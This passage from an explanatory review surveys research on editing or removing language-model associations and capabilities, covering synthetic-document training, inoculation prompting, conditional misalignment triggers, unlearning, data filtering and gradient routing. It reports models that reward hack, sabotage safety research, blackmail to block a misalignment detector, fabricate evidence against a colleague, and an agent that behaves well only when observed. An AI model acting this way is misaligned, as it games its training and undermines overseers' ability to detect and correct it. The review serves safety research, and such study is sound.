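A successful probe does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect the probe partly detected this difference. They also studied only separate facts and did not then train the models on anything else. A link between traits matters most during such training, because it determines what else the model learns.

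### Teaching a model that reward hacking is acceptable

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) carried out that harder test. They started from an experiment at Anthropic in which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with flawed tests. The models learned reward hacking, exploiting the flaws to earn the reward without solving the task. They also became broadly misaligned, for example by sabotaging safety research. An inoculation prompt that described hacking as acceptable prevented most of this broader misalignment.

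An inoculation prompt has to be present during the training that causes the problem, so it helps only a developer who controls that training. It can also make a model learn to reward hack sooner. Jose and Stastny asked whether training on documents beforehand could have the same protective effect. If a model already believed that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, learning to hack might no longer make it malicious. There was good reason to expect this to work, because the same idea works in a prompt and Slocum and colleagues had found that beliefs learned from documents were robust.

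The researchers generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, set in a world where developers welcome reward hacking because it exposes flaws in their tests. One is a magazine essay from 2035 about an invented "Cooperative Debugging Paradigm". They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and an equal number of ordinary ones. They then gave it 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail. The system prompt described how to cheat by making the program exit before the tests ran or by hard-coding the outputs the tests expected.

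Before the reinforcement learning, the documents seemed to have worked. The model described reward hacking more favourably than the original model did on every test, including those in which it had to criticise its own answer or debate another model. It also gave higher ratings to the kind of cheating solution it would later learn to write.

The researchers then trained both models to hack and measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor and covered behaviour such as deceiving users and helping with clearly harmful plans. The ninth came from a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would detect misalignment. The tenth came from one in which the model could invent evidence against a human colleague to gain more influence.

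The five runs that started from the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. The four that started from the model trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and averaged higher on each of the ten measures. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of five and four, only the actual one gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/126 (about 0.008), the smallest possible with so few runs. By contrast, models trained to hack with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

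Some of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the rate of misaligned responses in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, and the researchers are not sure why. Mixing the documents with much more ordinary text did not prevent this increase. Excluding this scenario, the average score before reinforcement learning was 0.265 for the original model and 0.298 for the model trained on the documents. Learning to hack raised the original model's score by 0.033 and the other model's by 0.134. When the researchers instead trained the latter on the same problems with the flaws repaired, its score rose by only 0.036, so most of the 0.134 increase came from learning to hack.

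The model trained on the documents also learned to hack sooner, so another possible explanation is that it had more training in hacking. Jose and Stastny consider this unlikely. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens the better ones, so it has nothing left to strengthen once every attempt succeeds by cheating. Both kinds of model reached a hacking rate of nearly 100%, and misalignment stopped rising at that point.

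### Approval without protection

A model can express approval of reward hacking and still become malicious when it learns to hack, possibly because the documents added a favourable link without weakening the old unfavourable one. Suppose the model's stated opinion of hacking is the strength of hacking's link to helpfulness minus that of its link to misconduct. If pretraining sets these at 0 and 2, the opinion is −2. If the documents then raise the link to helpfulness to 5 and leave the other at 2, the opinion becomes 3 and the model defends hacking in a debate. But training the model to hack still strengthens misconduct through the old link.

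The documents could even strengthen the old link. An essay that explains why people no longer fear reward hacking also has to explain why they once did, and the magazine essay opens with a warning about an AI system that pursues points at the expense of its task. If such passages raise the link to misconduct from 2 to 3, the model's opinion is still favourable, at 2, but learning to hack produces more misconduct than before. Jose and Stastny likewise suggest that their documents strengthened the association between hacking and misalignment, though they did not measure this inside the model.

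To test whether documents could create a link that the model did not already have, they wrote about 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) set in a world where AI systems that exploit loopholes, or "reward hack", also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. The original model had no strong existing link, since training it to reward hack did not noticeably change how often it gave consequentialist reasons on ethical questions. Training on the documents alone also changed its answers little. But when the model was trained on the documents and then trained to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Documents can therefore change what a model learns from later training, even when that training includes no ethical questions.

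Jose and Stastny cite a similar result from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which used documents to link certain cheese preferences with pro-American values. Training a model in one trait then also strengthened the other. In both experiments, the documents linked traits that had been largely unrelated.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can form new associations much more easily than they can override old ones. The amount of text alone does not explain the contrast, because the attempt to break the old link used over three times as many tokens as the successful attempt to form a new one. But the experiments differed in purpose as well as in the age of the link, since one was meant to cause a change during later training and the other to prevent one. A cleaner comparison would first teach a model the link between hacking and consequentialism, then try to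 break it with a second set of documents. If that also failed, the difficulty would lie in breaking links of any age.

Jose and Stastny acknowledge that their distinction is a simplification, since the documents meant to break the old link also formed a new one between hacking and helpfulness. They tested one model on one set of programming tasks, and trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Documents about the two specific hacks might have worked better than a general defence of reward hacking, and a company could use far more text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model's stated views can be misleading, but weaker evidence that documents can never break an old association.

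Inoculation prompting has also not worked in every experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Their models did not become misaligned consistently, which would have made a benefit hard to detect. Jose and Stastny reply that their comparison does not depend on this result, because inoculation prompting worked in their setting.

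### Documents about well-behaved AI in a stronger model

The documents about aligned AI that Tice and colleagues used in pretraining had seemed more successful at changing an old association. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AI systems that behave well, a second copy on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, programming and other reasoning. They left out safety training because it might have hidden the effect.

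On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the copy trained on good examples chose the aligned action most often and the copy trained on bad examples chose it least often, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the questions that had no matching documents.

These differences mostly disappeared in other kinds of test. There were seven tests in conversation, including one based on real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception. On five of them, the copies trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. The copy trained on good examples did better in a scenario about blackmail, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. On all seven tests, both did at least as well as the copy without extra documents. This suggests that reading about alignment may matter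 more than whether the AI in the story behaves well.

When the three copies of the model carried out tasks with tools, their average scores did not differ significantly. The copy trained on good examples did best when it could falsify logs, but worst when it had to verify a long document. On most of the conversational tests, further reinforcement learning had more effect than either set of documents.

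The timing of the documents probably does not fully explain the weaker results, since adding them only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well in the original study. The amount of text may matter more. Tice and colleagues used roughly 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, 16 times as many as OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers describe their results as preliminary and think other kinds of document, such as explanations of a model's rules, might work better.

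Documents also failed to help in a different setting that Jose and Stastny describe. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-Tuning*, studied models trained to comply with every request, which developers use to test what a model can do without its refusals. This training can affect more than compliance. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o trained this way gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and that further fine-tuning on some harmless datasets raised the rate to as much as three times that. Khursheed and colleagues tried to prevent these wider effects with synthetic documents and with chat examples based on a constitution, a written set of principles. Adding the documents to the chat examples did not improve alignment, and it increased misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts.

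### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

*Conditional misalignment* shows that three common remedies can leave this kind of misalignment behind: mixing harmful training examples with harmless ones, training the model on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. The researchers tested the resulting models with ordinary questions, then with the same questions plus a cue that resembled the harmful training data. The table shows how often models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers.

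| Model and training | Cue | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | The same request | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | A statement that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

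The remedies differ a lot in how much misalignment they leave. Training on harmless chats afterwards removed nearly all of it even with the cue, while mixing the two kinds of data removed it only from the ordinary tests. The result in the last row also weakens the earlier finding by Betley and colleagues that a teaching purpose prevented misalignment, since their ordinary questions contained no reminder of teaching. In GPT-4o, the rate of misalignment with such a reminder was only 0.3%, so the reminder's effect depends on the model.

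A small example shows why mixing fails. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is the sum of a general part *g*, which applies everywhere, and a contextual part *c*, which applies only when code is present. Training on insecure code pushes *g* + *c* towards 1 but doesn't determine how the total is split between them. Harmless chats contain no code, so adding them pushes *g* towards 0. The model can fit both kinds of example with *g* = 0 and *c* = 1. It then answers ordinary questions well but misbehaves when a prompt resembles code. More harmless chats would not help, because *g* is already 0. To reduce *c*, a developer would need harmless examples that contain code.

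The cue is narrow, but in real models it brings out the full range of emergent misalignment, including on subjects unrelated to programming. The cue can also be hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers mixed ordinary recipes with fish recipes that contained poison. A model trained on a mix with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

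Inoculation prompting can create new triggers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in the same format as those 90 examples. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the new models called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies when the instruction was absent, but nearly always when it was present. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, made them do so in a substantial share of replies. When the researchers used a different inoculation prompt, only instructions very close to that prompt had this effect.

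These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers, mostly written by people or other models, whereas reinforcement learning uses a model's own attempts. To approximate reinforcement learning, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt and then trained it on them. Under the original prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Under harmless variants of the prompt, it gave none. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misaligned answers under the original prompt. The rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it. These results may partly explain why Anthropic found inoculation prompting effective in reinforcement learning, where MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a reduction of 75 to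 90%.

In Anthropic's experiment, misalignment was also limited to certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* reports that safety training on conversations reduced misalignment to zero in similar conversations, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misalignment.

### Why the old link survives

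The simplest explanation is that the components behind the old association remain intact, like the toxic vectors in GPT-2 after preference training or the attention heads that still produced a supposedly replaced fact. Developers often cannot delete these components because the model also uses them for other things. *Conditional misalignment* describes earlier work on hidden triggers that make a model switch language. The attention heads that responded to the trigger were largely the same heads that normally determine the output language, so deleting them would also damage ordinary translation.

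The old behaviour can return because its machinery is intact. To explain why later training favours it, Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining is simply much larger than any attempt to correct it. A trillion tokens of pretraining, for example, would be 5,000 times as much text as their 200 million tokens of documents. The results of Slocum and colleagues fit this explanation, since documents worked best for claims that earlier training barely covered and worst for claims that contradicted basic science. *Conditional misalignment* similarly suggests that inoculation prompts work less well when the unwanted behaviour is already more strongly linked to misalignment. Its evidence is only a rough ordering of three experiments that differed in several other ways.

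Scale cannot fully explain the difficulty, because the same 200 million tokens did change what the model said about reward hacking. Jose and Stastny note that Slocum and colleagues implanted robust beliefs with as few as 5 million tokens. Changing a model's stated view seems to take much less text than changing the associations that shape its learning. Perhaps many documents discuss reward hacking directly, so training on them mainly changes how the model discusses it. The link between cheating and other misconduct is spread across many stories about people and machines, few of which mention reward hacking.

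A behaviour can also have many routes leading to it, and an edit may change only some of them. Suppose the old answer, "Joe Biden", receives 2 points through a neuron layer and 1 point through each of two attention heads. An engineer deletes the neuron layer's contribution and gives "Donald Trump" 3 points there, so the new answer wins 3 to 2. If a prompt that mentions Biden doubles the contribution of both heads, the old answer wins 4 to 3. The edit worked as designed, but an ordinary test would not reveal the two remaining routes.

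The same may apply to traits, since blocking one persona feature would leave others available to later training. The model with the false law of gravity is a simple example of separate routes to a fact, since it used the law in calculations but rejected it in critiques. Testing only one of these would have given the wrong impression of what the model had learned.

Jose and Stastny propose using later training to test whether an edit changed the associations that matter. If the developer can predict from the edited model's behaviour what it will learn next, the edit probably did. A developer can try this on a copy of the model before releasing it. The test is expensive, and it covers only the kinds of training the developer thinks to try, whereas teaching the belief in advance was meant to protect the model during training the developer does not control.

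## When is removing the capability, or never teaching it, the better choice?

An association edit changes only the links the developer knows about. In the worked example, the developer edited the readout that made the model manipulate users. Suppose the model also has a third readout that nobody has noticed, which uses *m* to select customers who gave in to pressure last time and should be called again. The edit leaves this readout working, but removing *m* disables every readout that depends on it, including those the developer never found.

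### Knowing only what the task needs

In 2023, Casper argued that a model in a high-stakes role should be narrow, knowing only what the role requires, mainly because a model cannot misuse an ability it does not have. By then, jailbreaks and fine-tuning had repeatedly brought back abilities that developers had trained models not to show, in one case with only ten training examples. Testing will not reveal every such ability, because a model may have a hidden trigger, behave well only during tests, or be useful to criminals in a way that nobody has imagined. Casper did not ask for every model to be narrow, and he accepted that the list of required abilities might be long.

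He separated a whitelist approach, which keeps only the abilities on a list, from a blacklist approach, which removes only the abilities on a list. A hospital might want a model that summarises patients' notes. With a whitelist of English and medicine, the model would lose the ability to write malicious software even if nobody at the hospital had thought about that risk. A blacklist would remove that ability only if somebody had thought to list it, so it gives much less protection against failures nobody foresaw.

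A whitelist is harder to put into practice. Casper noted that large models forget little when developers fine-tune them on something else. The developer therefore has to select the training data from the start or distil the model on only the wanted tasks. A general chatbot would also need a very long whitelist, because people ask it about history, locks, poisons and fraud, and answering some of these questions well requires an understanding of manipulation. The argument for a whitelist is strongest when the model has a single task.

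### Knowledge that a hostile model would need

Roger, who designed the relearning test with Deeb, made a related argument in 2024 about both human misuse and AI systems that might try to take power. Training a model to have good intentions gives no protection if the training fails and nobody notices. Removing the knowledge needed for a takeover makes the attempt harder whatever the model's intentions.

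He sorted this knowledge by how hard it would be to rediscover. Some information is very hard to work out from scratch. For example, a model couldn't deduce the layout of a particular data centre by thinking alone. Removing such information helps even if the model can reason at length in a way that nobody can follow. A model could rediscover other information with enough thinking, perhaps a general method for hiding one program inside another. Removing this still helps if the model reasons in writing and someone monitors the text, because the monitor could see the model working out the method.

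Roger thought the approach could cover most skills too, since writing Python, for example, requires knowledge of its syntax and of patterns such as recursion. One reader pointed to research suggesting that networks store unrelated facts and learned skills in different kinds of circuit, in which case a method that removes facts might not remove skills. Roger accepted that developers cannot reasonably remove some abilities, and that the approach would not protect anyone from a radically superintelligent system. He thought it would have a practical advantage over other safeguards until such systems exist, because developers can measure whether the information is gone.

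### Limits that hold in every context

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, argue that developers should stop treating restricting capabilities as part of alignment. Alignment makes a model follow human intentions and values, and what these require depends on the context. Capability control sets limits that apply to everyone. Under such a limit, a model would not give anyone detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, whatever reason they offered.

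Alignment in this sense mostly edits associations, because it changes what a request leads to. Capability control is broader than removal, because Siddiqui and colleagues also include filters on a model's input and output, which only suppress a capability. They want to combine controls on the training data, the weights and the surrounding system, because each has a different weakness. Filters on training data miss documents, further training can reverse a change to the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can bypass the surrounding system.

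Siddiqui and colleagues argue that separate limits are not redundant even if a perfectly aligned model would refuse dangerous requests, because a judgement that depends on context fails when an attacker lies about the context. This is a good argument for removing knowledge or never teaching it, since a lie cannot restore missing knowledge. It is a weaker argument for an output filter, which an attacker can still try to evade.

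A second objection is that dangerous knowledge is too interconnected with everything else to remove without harming general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that perfect removal is difficult, but they think making attacks harder is worthwhile because most attackers have limited resources. They also conjecture that controlling capabilities causes most of the performance loss usually blamed on alignment. They offer only indirect support for this, such as the fact that safety-trained models tend to refuse harmless requests. If they are right, strict limits on capabilities reduce performance more than developers now realise.

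### When anyone can retrain the model

In the worked example, somebody could reverse the association edit by moving one weight past 1. A company can prevent this by keeping its weights private, but once it publishes them, anyone can do it, and the company cannot recall the copies. A person who downloads the model can also run it without the filters, monitors or identity checks that the company uses with its own copy. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider control over the training data the most robust protection for open-weight models.

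*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes a different protection, which is to make the retraining itself fail. Many language models contain gates, each of which computes a number *u* from its input h and passes it through a smooth function φ. During fine-tuning, the update to a gate's weights is proportional to

c φ′(u) h

where φ′ is the slope of φ and *c* depends on the rest of the network. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10. The method finds gates that matter for learning the forbidden skill and trains the model to keep their *u* far below zero, so ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes them.

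However, an attacker who holds the weights can change them in other ways and might reset the gates. A sealed model would also be harder to evaluate. If it still contained some of the knowledge, the relearning test might fail to bring it out, and the developer could conclude that the capability was missing when it was only locked.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

If a model never learns a capability, developers don't have to suppress it later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They first had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology, then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and needed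 no further review. In the full pipeline, a small classifier screened the rest and removed only those it labeled dangerous. The strictest version removed all documents with two or more terms, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, far above chance. They dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no decline.

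O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps at most. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU that makes the activations for harmful text perpendicular to their original direction. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Without filtering, honest users could therefore restore a dangerous capability by accident.

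Ten thousand steps is still a modest obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training data. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce and are only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. The experiment is weak evidence about very capable models, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original WMDP biology questions.

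Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt. When the researchers asked 1,000 questions about biology papers and put the abstract with the answer before each one, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. This weakness may matter less than it seems, since someone who has already found the right paper can read it without a model. A company could also make use of it by giving vetted researchers a filtered model connected to a database of sensitive papers.

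Roger had also suggested training a model on documents with false facts about a dangerous subject, so that it could not tell which of its facts were true. O'Brien and colleagues tried this, using a language model to rewrite dangerous documents with errors. They found no convincing benefit beyond filtering, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about the subject from these documents to guess better. The documents were also rewritten separately, which may have left no coherent false picture for the models to learn. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues had implanted false beliefs using synthetic documents that all described one consistent world.

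### Confining a capability to removable weights

A filter misses some documents, and the model learns from these as usual. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that keeps the dangerous documents in the training data but controls which weights learn from them. In ordinary training, corrections based on the network's prediction errors pass back through its layers. Gradient routing multiplies these corrections by a mask that depends on the text. For a text about viruses, the mask can be 1 for a chosen block of neurons and 0 for the others, so that only that block learns from the text. The developer deletes the block after training.

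Suppose predicting text about viruses requires a total strength of 1, which can come from the removable block, *b*, or from the rest of the network, *r*. Both start at 0, and the developer has labelled only half of the virus documents. If the developer filters out the labelled half, training on the other half eventually raises *r* to 1, so the model still learns about viruses. With gradient routing, training on the labelled documents raises only *b*, while training on the unlabelled ones raises *b* and *r* equally. If the two kinds of document alternate, *b* rises twice as fast as *r*, and they stop at ⅔ and ⅓. Deleting the block then leaves a strength of ⅓, compared with 1 under filtering.

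Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, because the block learns what other parts of the model would otherwise have learned. Absorption works only if the block takes part in predictions on unlabelled text. They're separated in DEMix, an older design in which one sub-network handled only the labelled text. In an experiment with DEMix, deleting this sub-network did not remove the model's knowledge of the subject unless every relevant document had a label.

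The researchers tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to write stories about forests. When some of the forest stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed this ability better than filtering the training data did, even after brief retraining, but it did more harm to the model's performance on other stories. When all the forest stories had labels, filtering resisted retraining best.

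They also tried to remove virology from a 700-million-parameter model by routing just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the block at first damaged ordinary text even more than virology. The researchers then repaired the model on ordinary text and retrained it on two documents about dangerous biology. Afterward, its loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on such documents and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. On a geometric average, the model therefore gave the correct next token a probability about 17% lower on dangerous biology and 3% lower on ordinary text. The removal was selective but far from complete.

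Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by masking the updates to the weights directly. They also switched off the removable weights during training on text known to be safe, which trained the other weights to work without them. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, they tried to remove Spanish but left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

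In a second experiment, the researchers removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained it on biology. It took 350 steps to match an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with RMU took 50 steps.

### One model with several removable parts

Wybitul proposed a model in which each sensitive subject has its own small module. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built something similar, but their modules form during pretraining instead of through distillation. Their method, GRAM, adds one small module per subject to each layer. Text about virology, for example, always trains the virology module but trains the shared weights only some of the time. They pretrained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear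 physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The model's owner can switch on any of 16 combinations of modules, whereas filtering would require a separately trained model for each combination.

The compute ratio measures how much a model has learned, as the fraction of a standard model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a smaller test on children's stories, the ratio for one removed topic was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering, so GRAM came close to filtering. But a ratio of 0.61 means that the model still predicted the removed topic as well as a standard model did about three fifths of the way through its training, presumably because stories on other topics contain much of what a model needs to learn to predict any story.

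When half of the data had no labels, Roland and colleagues found that GRAM removed capabilities much better than filtering. Across the models they trained, which had 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing virology left larger models further behind standard models of the same size. Larger models still retained more virology knowledge than smaller ones, however, and an attacker benefits from the absolute amount. To test resistance to retraining, the researchers used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. They have not yet worked out how to make a GRAM model follow instructions.

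These methods require the developer to plan the removable parts before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead tries to move hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model that has already learned it. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain several sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. When the researchers added new experts, trained them with the masking rule from Shilov and colleagues and then deleted them, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP because the original experts still held the knowledge. The complete method moved more of the knowledge, but deleting the new experts still left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the biology score in the rest of the model, which a further clean-up step had to remove. Keeping knowledge out of the shared weights seems easier than moving it out later.

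### What filters miss and what they take away

According to Shilov and colleagues, the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of dangerous documents, but 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. A less strict filter would keep more harmless documents but miss more dangerous ones. Shilov and colleagues also cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so larger models may need more accurate filters. O'Brien and colleagues are more optimistic and regard building better classifiers as a manageable engineering problem.

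The Wikipedia experiment shows the same trade-off. Removing only the articles labelled as biology left biological knowledge in articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Removing those articles as well further reduced the model's knowledge of these subjects. Routing removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the related knowledge than the stricter filter, but training needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

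Mistakes in a filter are also hard to predict and correct. Roger pointed out that experiments on small models do not fully predict which forbidden facts a large model can guess from the remaining text. If a developer discovers a mistake after pretraining, they have to pretrain the model again, whereas repeating a failed association edit takes much less compute.

The lost knowledge also has good uses. Cloud and colleagues warn that a filter broad enough to keep a model from helping with a weapon could make it useless for biology. They hope gradient routing can isolate a smaller set of abilities, but accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM, also acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

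### Tendencies are harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues also asked why filtering worked for dangerous biology when filtering out toxic and other harmful text had sometimes made models less safe. They suggest that filtering works better on precise knowledge found in few documents, such as facts about a virus, because a model that never saw those documents is unlikely to produce those facts. Insulting someone or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from many kinds of text.

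They checked this on models from Maini and colleagues and found that filtering out harmful text did not consistently make the models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. The explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, because the studies behind it differed not only in the target but also in model size and training. A better test would filter the same training data for a dangerous subject in one model and for a tendency in another.

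Gradient routing may be able to isolate some tendencies that a filter cannot. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid, where they wanted it to reach a diamond and not a ghost. They could see which one it reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes those were. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when they could see the result and to seek a nearby ghost when they could not. With gradient routing, they used the visible episodes to train one module to reach the diamond and another to reach the ghost, then ran the agent with only the diamond module. With 5% of the results visible, this method performed about as well as the others did with six times as many.

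In this grid, each visible episode had one clear outcome, and the agent still worked without the ghost module. Cloud and colleagues caution that, in general, an agent may not behave coherently after such a deletion. A module for deception would be much harder to separate, because deception draws on abilities that honest tasks also need.

### Which aim suits which threat?

For bias, as for manipulation but not virology, editing an association is usually better than removing a concept. Suppose a model that ranks job applications gives women lower scores for engineering posts. If the developer removed the concept of gender, the model could no longer detect that an advertisement discourages women from applying. It would be better to edit the link between gender and the score. Removal might suit a narrow tool that has no other use for the concept, but the tool could still give women lower scores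 based on clues such as first names.

The table shows which of the two aims suits each of the main threats. Both suit a model's own misbehaviour, because editing makes the model less inclined to misbehave and removing selected knowledge limits the damage if the edit fails.

| Threat | Better aim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a closed model | Both | The company controls retraining and access, so it can keep most dual-use knowledge for honest users and change how the model responds to harmful requests. Removal suits the few subjects in which one successful attack would outweigh the benefits. |
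| Misuse of open weights | Removal, preferably by never teaching the capability | Anyone can retrain an edited association or leave out the controls around the model. If the model lacks the knowledge, an attacker has to find it and supply it. |
| The model's own misbehaviour | Both | A tendency such as deception has no separate set of documents to filter out, and the model needs the concept to recognise deception by others. Details of how developers monitor the model are a better target for removal. |
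| Bias | Editing | The model needs concepts such as gender to understand people and notice discrimination. The fault lies in what it links to them. |
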